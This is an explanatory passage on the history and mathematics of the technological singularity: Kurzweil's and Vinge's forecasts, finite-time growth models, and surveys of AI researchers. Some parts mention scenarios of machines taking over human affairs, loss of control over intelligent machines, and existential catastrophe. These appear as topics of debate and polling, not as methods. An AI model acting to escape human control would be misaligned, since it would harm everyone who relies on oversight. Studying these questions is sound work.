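In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil bases the date 2045 on estimates of computing power. He assumes that a brain does about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, so ten billion brains, slightly more than there are people, do about 10<sup>26</sup>. He expects $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends $1 trillion a year on computers, it will add about 10<sup>35</sup> calculations per second each year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

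Kurzweil's date of 2045 marks the crossing of a threshold and doesn't require any single event. He set the threshold at a billion because he wanted the singularity to stand for a profound change in what humans can do. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold of a million would make the date about ten years earlier, and a brain that does 1,000 times as many calculations as he assumed would make it about ten years later. Large errors in the inputs therefore matter less, provided the exponential growth continues.

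A fast computer still needs the right program, and Kurzweil expected scientists to find it by scanning the brain and copying its methods. He therefore predicted human-level AI in 2029, 16 years before his date for the singularity.

Kurzweil expected people to merge with computers in the years before 2045. Tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect its neurons to computers, and the artificial part of a person's thinking would grow exponentially while the biological part stayed the same. By 2045 most thinking would be artificial, though Kurzweil would still call it human. This merger is the third of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. Vinge feared that it might create a sinister elite and dissolve the self, whereas Kurzweil presented it as the next stage in a development that people would mostly welcome.

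### Were the milestones chosen to fit?

Kurzweil extended his law beyond computers with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It begins with the origin of life and ends with inventions such as the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other the time until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that heads towards zero. On this chart, evolution and technology form a single process that has been speeding up for billions of years.

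Critics, including the biologist P. Z. Myers, objected that Kurzweil had picked events that fitted the line. People remember the recent past in much more detail than the distant past. Someone listing events might count the telephone, the computer and the personal computer separately, but treat the whole invention of stone tools as one.

An example shows how this could produce the line. Suppose you choose events that happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on. Each gap is half the age of the earlier event, so on logarithmic scales the points lie exactly on a straight line, with the gaps shrinking towards zero today. Someone in 1500 who chose events the same way would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking towards zero in 1500. Kevin Kelly made a similar point about the chart in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*.

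Kurzweil responded by plotting 15 lists of events from other people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The points were more scattered, but the trend was the same. This is a good answer to the charge that he chose the events himself, but a weaker one to the charge of bias towards the recent past, because modern people compiled all 15 lists and could share that bias. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had gathered many of the lists for his own research, thought the rate of change would soon peak and then fall.

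Kurzweil's figures for computing are much better evidence, because we can look up a machine's price and speed without deciding which events in history matter. But they cover only about a century and one kind of technology. They can support a forecast of how much computing people will be able to buy, but are little help in deciding whether the evolution of the eye belongs on the same curve.

### Three schools and nine meanings

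In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Yudkowsky sorted these claims into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger claim that its followers often add.

| School | Example | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technology helps to create more technology, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can forecast when new technologies will arrive |
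| Event horizon | Vinge | Technology will produce minds more intelligent than ours | Nobody less intelligent can predict what such minds will do |
| Intelligence explosion | Good | More intelligent minds will create minds more intelligent still | The process runs away, far faster than any earlier trend |

The core claims are compatible, and Yudkowsky thought they supported one another, but the strong claims conflict. Using Moore's law to predict what computers will do in 2099, long after machines have overtaken us, contradicts both of the other schools. If there is an event horizon, nobody can make that forecast. The forecast will be far too low if there is an intelligence explosion, because minds that think much faster than human engineers will be designing the chips.

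The other two schools also conflict. Believers in the intelligence explosion expect machines to improve themselves until they approach the limits of physics, which is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do.

Vinge used the hardware trend to date the singularity but declined to say what would follow. It is consistent to trust the trend up to that point and not beyond it. Kurzweil continued his predictions past 2045 and described intelligence spreading from the Earth into the universe.

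Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who studies the long-term future, listed nine meanings of "singularity" in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2010): accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a phase transition to new forms of organisation, a complexity disaster, an inflexion point and infinite progress.

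Some of these meanings are nearly opposites. At an inflexion point, progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down, as in the middle of an S-curve. In a complexity disaster, society becomes so interconnected that it grows unstable and reaches a crisis. Somebody who says the singularity will happen in 2045 could therefore mean that progress will become infinite then, or that it will begin to slow.

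Philosophers have to narrow the idea down to test it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad defines the singularity in three parts: a quantity, a claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will cause a break in human history. Kurzweil's version fits this definition easily, with computing power as the quantity. Vinge's fits less well because its essential part is superhuman intelligence, and he didn't offer a way to measure intelligence.

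### The debate that Hanson organised

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to discuss one version of the singularity at a time. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about it ranged so widely that nobody examined any part for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Good, Drexler and Stent were invited but sent no comment. An open discussion followed for two weeks on the email list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

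People who heard about the singularity usually doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. Vinge noticed that most of the 13 accepted this was possible and instead attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He had sometimes put that claim very strongly. In a 1995 *Wired* article recorded by Elon University, he says that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

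Hanson objected to the comparison between people and goldfish. A goldfish can't understand us because it can't think abstractly, so its failure doesn't show whether one abstract thinker could understand a better one. People already have general ideas about minds, from computer science, psychology and other fields, and can apply them to minds more capable than their own. Hanson (1998) had said a couple of months earlier, in *Incomprehensible Minds*, that these sciences must have failed terribly if superintelligences were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants.

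We can use economics and natural selection to predict behaviour without following anyone's thoughts, just as we can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting her next move. Bostrom argued in his comment that if several superintelligences compete, some of what they do should follow from economic rationality, such as trading when both sides gain. Under natural selection, kinds of mind that make more copies of themselves than others will become common, however strange their reasons are.

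The programmer Hal Finney gave insects as an example in a message from the discussion, included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it treats people as large animals and flies away, which is often the right thing to do. Fleas and lice have also lived off us for thousands of years without understanding us.

These are useful predictions, but they leave out a lot. The butterfly's instinct doesn't prepare it for insecticide. Bostrom's argument also requires several competing superintelligences, and he suspected there might be only one. Its behaviour would then depend on its goals, which he thought people could predict if they knew its makers' values and the makers had made no serious mistake.

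Bostrom also pointed out that if the world after the singularity is completely unpredictable, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well, because no action can be expected to help. Vinge himself assumed, in his advice about the avalanche, that some pushes are better than others.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than any in the past. He still felt that the stronger claim was right, but he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. Perhaps the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no larger than a human's, and it might make decisions much as we do, but with extraordinarily good intuition supplied by vast unconscious work.

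Hanson was satisfied with the milder claim and said that timing was now the main issue. Most people would accept that our descendants might become incomprehensible over a billion years. But Vinge thought this was likely within a few years of the first superhuman machine, and Hanson wanted an argument for that.

Vinge still relied on the comparison with evolution, in which faster simulation brings faster progress. Hanson objected that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's thinking power to make a difference, and would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double only about every two years, some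 ten times as fast as it would at 3.5 per cent annual growth, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

Hanson wanted an analysis, but Vinge offered a ranking of outcomes, while calling it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden singularity in a network of many small computers. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle" and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint was a little unfair to the 1993 paper, which gave reasons for expecting the changes to be fast, but Hanson was right that those reasons amounted to an analogy.

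Others on the list wanted to discuss more than Vinge's version. Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it, and that facts about the world therefore mattered more than what Vinge thought.

Mike Lorrey suggested that the singularity was a horizon nobody would ever reach. As people improved their own minds, they would see further, and the point where the future became incomprehensible would recede. This would fit Kurzweil's idea of a merger, in which people change along with the technology. Vinge agreed that somebody who became superhuman might see it that way, but he kept the term "singularity". He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. The child could be called an enhanced embryo, but the difference is so large that it seems odd to describe it as the same individual seeing a bit further.

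Hanson later wrote his own article on the economics of the singularity. In a draft he quotes on his blog, he says that our grandchildren's economy may follow a break as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Vinge praised the article for its "spectacular insights" and for avoiding much of the "distracting weirdness", but added that the later part necessarily contained some of it.

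## Can growth reach infinity in finite time?

In mathematics, a growing quantity can become infinite in finite time if its percentage growth rate rises fast enough as the quantity gets larger. World population followed this kind of curve for centuries, then stopped following it. Several people have since drawn similar curves for AI.

A mathematical singularity often comes from dividing by zero. For example, 1/*x* is 10 when *x* is 0.1 and 1,000 when *x* is 0.001, and it has no value when *x* is 0. If a growth formula contains such a division and the denominator shrinks to zero on a certain day, the formula gives infinity on that day.

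### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year. Something that doubles each year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup> in a hundred, but it always remains finite. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns therefore gives no mathematical singularity if the doubling time stays the same.

One equation covers exponential growth and its faster and slower relatives:

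*dx*/*dt* = *k* · *x*<sup>1+*e*</sup>

Here *x* is the quantity, *t* is time in years and *dx*/*dt* is how fast *x* is growing. The constant *k* scales the growth rate, and the constant *e* (not the number 2.718) sets how strongly the percentage growth rate depends on size. Dividing both sides by *x* gives that percentage rate, *k* · *x<sup>e</sup>*, which stays constant as *x* grows if *e* is zero, rises if *e* is positive and falls if *e* is negative.

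To find *x* on any date, starting from *x*<sub>0</sub> at time zero:

1. Put everything involving *x* on one side: *x*<sup>−(1+*e*)</sup> *dx* = *k* *dt*.
2. Integrate both sides from time zero: (*x*<sub>0</sub><sup>−*e*</sup> − *x*<sup>−*e*</sup>) / *e* = *k* · *t*.
3. Rearrange: *x*(*t*) = [*x*<sub>0</sub><sup>−*e*</sup> − *e* · *k* · *t*]<sup>−1/*e*</sup>.

If *e* is above zero, the bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero when *t* = *x*<sub>0</sub><sup>−*e*</sup> / (*e* · *k*). Raising zero to a negative power means dividing by zero, so *x* is infinite then. If *e* is below zero, the bracket grows and *x* stays finite. If *e* is zero, step 2 doesn't work, and the solution is ordinary exponential growth.

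The table compares two quantities that both start at 1 and grow at 10 per cent a year at first (*k* = 0.1).

| Year | Exponential (*e* = 0) | Hyperbolic (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | Infinite |

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart for the first five years. The hyperbolic quantity doubles in 5 years, then in 2½, then in 1¼, and infinitely many such doublings fit into 10 years.

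The date depends heavily on *e*. *x* becomes infinite after 100 years if *e* is 0.1 instead of 1, and after 1,000 years if *e* is 0.01. Someone who has measured *e* as roughly zero therefore can't say whether the singularity is a century away or will never come.

Growth also has to be perfectly continuous to reach infinity in finite time. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that a version of its growth model that moves in separate steps never becomes infinite. In the example above, if growth is calculated only once a year, *x* is about 6 in year 10 and about 16,000 in year 15. It still grows explosively, but it is finite in every year.

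### The population curve of 1960

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the most famous curve of this kind in *Science*. They started from fruit flies in a bottle, which breed more slowly as it fills up because they compete for food and space. People can talk to each other and cooperate, so the three supposed that a larger human population would be better at overcoming hazards and would grow faster.

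They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. With *t* as the calendar year, the result was:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

The fit corresponds to an *e* of about 1, as in the right-hand column of the table. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. The final date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, giving a range of 2021 to 2032.

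The decimal .87 falls on 13 November, which is a Friday in 2026 and was von Foerster's birthday. The estimate had an 11-year margin, so naming a single day was clearly a joke, but it is harder to say how much of the rest was meant as one. The historian Alan MacEachern reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted in public that he was joking. His papers show that he and his co-authors first planned to have humanity "choke" on the day, then settled on "squeezed to death".

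The next table gives the curve's values, worked out from the formula, beside rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If the final date moves to 2032 and the other numbers stay the same, the curve still gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020.

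Demographers immediately objected that the population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to have a baby, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Each doubling on the curve takes about half the time left before the final date, so the curve broke this limit from about May 2025. The objection rules out the curve's last 18 months but doesn't apply to the 65 years before that.

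Harold Dorn, one of the critics, wrongly predicted two years after the paper that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time. The curve did better than demographers' own projections in the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. The actual population was above the curve until the early 1990s. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds it still slightly above the curve in 1994.

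### Why population left the curve

*Science* revisited the forecast in October 2026 in an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that he thinks the mathematics was sound, but that von Foerster mistook the temporary conditions of his own time for permanent ones. Better food, sanitation and medicine had cut death rates quickly, while families went on having many children.

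The growth rate of world population peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. It then fell as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took jobs, and people moved to cities. On the curve, by contrast, the growth rate rose from only about 1.5 per cent in 1963 to nearly 4 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020.

The forecast looked good for so long because population grew faster than the curve in the early 1960s and built up a lead that the curve took about 30 years to close. The process behind the forecast had stopped working long before this was visible in the totals. Anyone who fits a curve to AI progress could make the same mistake by checking only whether the latest point is still on the curve.

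Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes the process as a loop in which more people produced more technology, which fed more people. The second half of the loop broke in the 1960s because people who became richer stopped having more children. In the equation, *e* had been about 1 for centuries and then fell below zero, since the growth rate now went down as the population went up.

Von Foerster and his colleagues had similarly recommended halving the birth rate. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts today's rate at slightly less than half that of 1960.

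Birchenall gives an older example of the same error. Somebody in 200 BCE who extended the population trend since the start of farming would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000. He recommends the same caution about AI, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *El fin del mundo del 13 de noviembre de 2026*, because current progress can be real and important even if it doesn't accelerate for ever.

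In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette fitted similar curves to both population and economic output and got a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had already slowed, and took this as a sign that the world was entering a new regime. Their forecast is harder to refute than von Foerster's because, if this change smooths out the singularity in advance, the date could pass without anything remarkable happening.

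### Solomonoff's infinity point

Alexander suggests that AI might restore the loop. Rich societies don't use their money to have more children, but they could use it to build machines that do research. In 1965, Good described this kind of feedback but didn't model it. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) cites a model by the American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff as a simple early example.

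Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a time when a machine could do the work of a human computer scientist, and made these assumptions:

- Human computer scientists alone can double the computing power that a dollar buys every four years.
- Twice as many computer scientists, human or artificial, would do it in two years.
- Somebody spends a fixed sum every year on machines that work as computer scientists.

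He let *c* be the size of the whole research community and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, and set both to 1 at the start. *R* is the yearly spending. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. The equations are:

*dc*/*dt* = *R* · *x*

*d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = *A* · *c*

In the first, the community grows as money buys machines, and grows faster as they get cheaper. In the second, the percentage rate at which they get cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. *A* is 0.1733, which gives a doubling every four years when *c* is 1. Together the two equations give:

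*dc*/*dt* = *A* · (*c*² − 1) / 2 + *R*

The *c*² makes the growth hyperbolic, with an *e* of about 1 once *c* is large. With any spending above zero, the community becomes infinite, after about 4½ years if *R* is 1, 11 years if *R* is 0.1 and 21 years if *R* is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the date by only about 17 years, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper in the meantime.

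Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. Falling prices would bring that down to $100 million in 2025. If somebody then spent $10 million a year, the "infinity point" would come 11 years later, in about 2036. The forecast also depended on having the right programs, and he thought that a general theory of problem-solving might take 1 to 50 years.

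He didn't believe growth would actually become infinite. Scientists usually take an infinite result as a sign that their equations have stopped applying. He claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, but even that relies on the most doubtful part of the curve. With *R* at 0.1, *c* takes more than five years to double and nearly ten to reach 10. It reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity point, when the price of computing would have to halve every two weeks, faster than any factory could change its products.

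The second equation also assumes that research never gets harder, since the same number of researchers always brings the same percentage improvement. If each researcher instead adds a fixed amount to *x*, a given percentage gain takes ten times as much work when computers are ten times as good. Both *c* and *x* then grow exponentially and never become infinite. With *R* at 0.1, they eventually double about every five years.

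Solomonoff's equations would still reach infinity, but later, if the difficulty of research rose more slowly. For example, they would do so if each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the last, as with the chip figures in the debate over Good's argument.

In an afterthought, he suggested that returns might even increase. Two scientists have to put their ideas into words to share them, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything directly. He therefore expected, without evidence from machines, that a machine with twice the capacity would do much more than twice the research.

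### Yudkowsky's halving series

Yudkowsky made the same kind of argument without equations in a 1996 essay. In a later version, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, asks what happens to the doubling of computer speeds once AIs do the research. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the answer. If researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, AIs at the human level will take two years over the first doubling. They will then think twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, then three:

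2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings the machines would run about 1,000 times as fast, and only a day and a half of the four years would be left.

Yudkowsky's series depends on each doubling needing the same amount of work as the last. The table shows what happens if the work increases instead.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Years for the first three doublings | Outcome |
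|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5 | Infinite after 4 years |
| 15 per cent more | 2, 1.15, 0.66 | Infinite after 4.7 years |
| 50 per cent more | 2, 1.5, 1.13 | Infinite after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2 | Exponential, never infinite |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5 | Slower and slower |

Because each generation thinks twice as fast as the one before, research could get harder with each generation and the series would still end on a definite date, but only if the work grew by a fixed factor of less than two.

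A fixed delay is a bigger problem for the series. Suppose a factory needs three months to make each new generation of chips after the thinking is done. The doublings then take 2¼ years, 1¼ years, 9 months, 6 months and so on. Because none takes less than three months, infinitely many would take forever. Speeds would eventually rise 16-fold every year without becoming infinite. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AIs that improve only their own software. They would avoid the wait for factories but would still have to wait for experiments.

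The series also assumes that computer speed sets the speed of research, which isn't true while the researchers are human. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later post, Yudkowsky asks how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they had to use computers from 1998. He thinks it would be badly wrong to say their progress would fall to its 1998 level. Most of the thinking happens in the engineers' heads, so computer speed will set the speed of research only when machines can do nearly all of that thinking.

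Even then, faster computers may not be proportionally better at research. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, gives chess as an example. The best programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power available to them rose exponentially. A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent can expect to win 64 per cent of the time, and on this evidence each further 100 points required multiplying the computing power again.

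If research skill behaved like a chess rating, computing power would still grow faster than exponentially, because better researchers would keep raising its growth rate. But each equal rise in the growth rate would require multiplying computing power by the same factor again, and this feedback is too weak to make computing power infinite in finite time. An intelligence explosion could therefore be very fast without producing a singularity.

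### What economic history shows

In a 2000 paper, Hanson, who had organised the debate about Vinge, described past growth differently, as a series of exponential curves, and found that these fit estimates of world output over two million years well. He called each period of exponential growth a "growth mode" and identified three: hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew at a fairly steady rate within each mode, and each rate was very roughly a hundred times the one before.

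A hyperbola and a series of ever steeper exponentials look similar over long periods, but they lead to different forecasts. The growth rate rises continuously on a hyperbola, while on Hanson's account it stays steady until something as important as farming or industry appears. The fairly steady growth of the world economy since the middle of the twentieth century fits his account better.

He thought the pattern weakly suggested that a new mode might begin within the next century, with the economy doubling in days. The evidence is weak because there have been only two changes of mode. The pattern leads to infinite growth by a finite date only if new modes keep arriving for ever. If they did, and each brought the same total growth as the one before it but a hundred times as fast, they would all fit into a finite time, as Yudkowsky's doublings do.

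In a 2015 paper, the economist William Nordhaus tested for an "economic singularity", a point after which cheaper computing and better AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, whether this happens depends mostly on how easily computing can replace the other things the economy uses. If building a house takes an architect and a bricklayer, even free architectural software can't bring the cost of the house below the bricklayer's wages. If machines can lay the bricks too, cheaper computing keeps making houses cheaper, and people spend a growing share of their money on computing.

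Nordhaus therefore looked for signs of this kind of replacement in economic statistics, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital, especially computers and software. He found some of these signs, but most were absent, so he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI systems, so they can't show whether machines have since become better at replacing people.

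*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* points out that Nordhaus did not distinguish growth that becomes infinite on some date from growth that only keeps speeding up. His negative result counts against both, because both would have to begin with an acceleration, which he mostly did not find.

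## How did AI researchers and outside critics receive the singularity?

Until the early 2010s, most people who promoted the singularity were not professional AI researchers. Its supporters set up their own institute, conferences and mailing lists. Most researchers ignored the idea, and when a panel of them gave an opinion in 2009, it was sceptical. Other critics called the singularity a religion, and later a political ideology.

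### The people who carried the idea

The Extropians, whose email list hosted part of the 1998 debate about Vinge, were among the first to organise around the idea. In 1991 one of them, Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the singularity, but the word later came to mean someone who tries to bring it about.

Yudkowsky, who was on the same list, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at the age of 20, to make the singularity come sooner. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and he started working on how to build one that was. The institute changed direction with him. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later summary of its work by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave its aim as reducing "the risk of a catastrophe resulting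 from an intelligence explosion". The institute spent most of its time warning people, although critics often describe singularitarians as cheerful believers in progress.

From 2006 to 2012 the institute held a yearly Singularity Summit. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008*, the speakers at the 2008 meeting in San Jose included Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Marvin Minsky, the investor Peter Thiel and Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner. The organisers also invited John Horgan, a science journalist who had just attacked the singularity in print. *the singularity will go mainstream* (2008), a blog post by an attendee, predicted that people would soon be unable to dismiss the idea as irrelevant. The blogger imagined a business meeting in which a colleague rejects a forecast of five trends because it leaves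 out the singularity.

Goertzel belonged to both camps. In 2008 he was the institute's director of research and was also organising the first full AGI conference, in Memphis, after his 2006 workshop. The AGI conferences were meant to win academic respect by presenting technical papers instead of speeches about the future. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) write that the vast majority of participants at the 2012 Oxford conference did technical work. They also call those who pursue general AI directly a "small minority" of the field.

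In a 2007 article that Fisher and Severini quote, Goertzel wrote that most AI researchers in universities and industry "remain deeply skeptical" of the kind of optimism in Kurzweil's book.

### A vote at the birthplace of AI

The field had grown wary after two slumps that each followed large promises, but it had not always found the subject absurd. Müller and Bostrom cite a 1972 poll in which the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists about machine intelligence. When asked whether machines might eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others called it "substantial".

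In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that gave AI its name. The audience voted on a series of questions, including the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence", which is close to the wording of the original proposal for the workshop.

| Earliest date | Votes | Share |
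|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| In 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| In 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| In more than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

At a conference marking AI's anniversary, 41 per cent of those who voted thought the field would never achieve its founders' goal. Kurzweil told the conference that a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years, and many disagreed. The founders were also divided. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured, while Oliver Selfridge didn't expect it by then. Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off, and that the danger was political.

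The poll is weaker evidence of expert opinion than it looks. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Luke Muehlhauser's warnings that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

The votes on another question from the same day support the second warning. Asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, only 15 of 110 voters said never. If the same people were voting, at least 20 or so of the 50 who had said "never" to the first question must have expected this to happen one day. They could hold both views if they took "every other aspect of human intelligence" to include something that a simulation of thought would leave out, such as awareness. In that case they were partly voting on strong AI in Searle's sense.

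### The engineers' magazine

In June 2008, *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the world's largest association of engineers, published a special issue on the singularity. Its executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, opened his introduction by noting that people had called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks", after the moment in some Christian beliefs when God lifts the faithful up to heaven. He nevertheless thought the subject was more than science fiction. Nanowerk's announcement of the issue says that the debate "is too rarely a real argument" and that people are too fixated on avoiding death.

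Several contributors were harsher. Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and thought scientists should work on the world's real problems instead. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, called the story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong" in his headline. He objected that people follow exponential growth to its logical end and arrive at conscious machines and tiny robots in the bloodstream. He thought this conclusion was so bold that it overcame people's natural disbelief.

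The magazine also asked well-known scientists and business people whether the singularity would happen. Gordon Moore, whose law had done more than anything else to make people expect it, said it would never happen.

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body in the United States, came closest to giving an official verdict. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008 to consider the long-term effects of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and the philosopher Margaret Boden.

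Horvitz acted because of pressure from outside the field. In *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009), he said he felt researchers would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati". He also thought something had changed in the previous five to eight years. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, with ideas that reminded him of the Rapture.

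After months of discussion by email and phone, the AI panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Horvitz chose the place partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for genetic engineering. The biologists had halted some experiments before they met because events were moving so fast, but the AI panel felt no such urgency. Its members described progress in their own field as somewhat disappointing.

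In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, published that August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" among the panel about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. According to The New York Times, the researchers also generally discounted the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. Vinge had thought a similar outcome the most likely in 1998.

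Panel members were more worried about problems that seemed closer. They discussed criminals who might use synthetic speech to impersonate people, and malicious software that could study a person for a long time before acting in secret. They also discussed who should pay when a machine makes a costly mistake, and how people would respond to machines that only appear to care about them.

Horvitz and Selman proposed that scientists share their reasons for feeling comfortable, but gave neither those reasons nor a vote count. Readers can't tell whether the panel had found a flaw in Good's argument, thought the explosion was too far away to matter, or just didn't want to be associated with the idea's supporters. The panel's scepticism still left the question open, since some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and separate its possible forms, which they thought would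 help people work out how likely each one was.

One member, David McAllester, who ran a computer science institute in Chicago, publicly disagreed with the overall view. Lance Fortnow (2009) described a conversation with him in *The Singularity*. McAllester wouldn't commit to a date, but he thought the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would "definitely happen eventually". He expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. Later, a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same, which he called an AI chain reaction. Only then would computers be able to do everything that people can.

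Fortnow, a computer scientist, didn't believe it. "We are more than Turing machines," he wrote, meaning that people think in ways no computer can. Several readers asked how we are more, and whether he could state it formally. One said he sounded like the nineteenth-century chemists who believed nobody could ever make organic compounds in a laboratory.

Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2009 the warnings came from outside AI, and the panel felt they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. He thought the main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work.

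### What the surveys found

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the terms "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and even "artificial intelligence", because these would have associated the survey with particular groups or opinions. Instead they coined "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They sent the questions to four groups.

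| Group | Replies | Even chance of such a machine by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Chance that the result is extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| People at the 2012 AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
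| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The first two columns of forecasts are medians and the last one is an average. "Extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe.

Only about 4 per cent of those who replied to Müller and Bostrom thought there would never be even a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, compared with the 41 per cent who voted "never" at Dartmouth. Much of the difference may come from the wording rather than from a change of opinion in the field, because Müller and Bostrom asked about doing jobs, while the Dartmouth question asked about every aspect of human intelligence.

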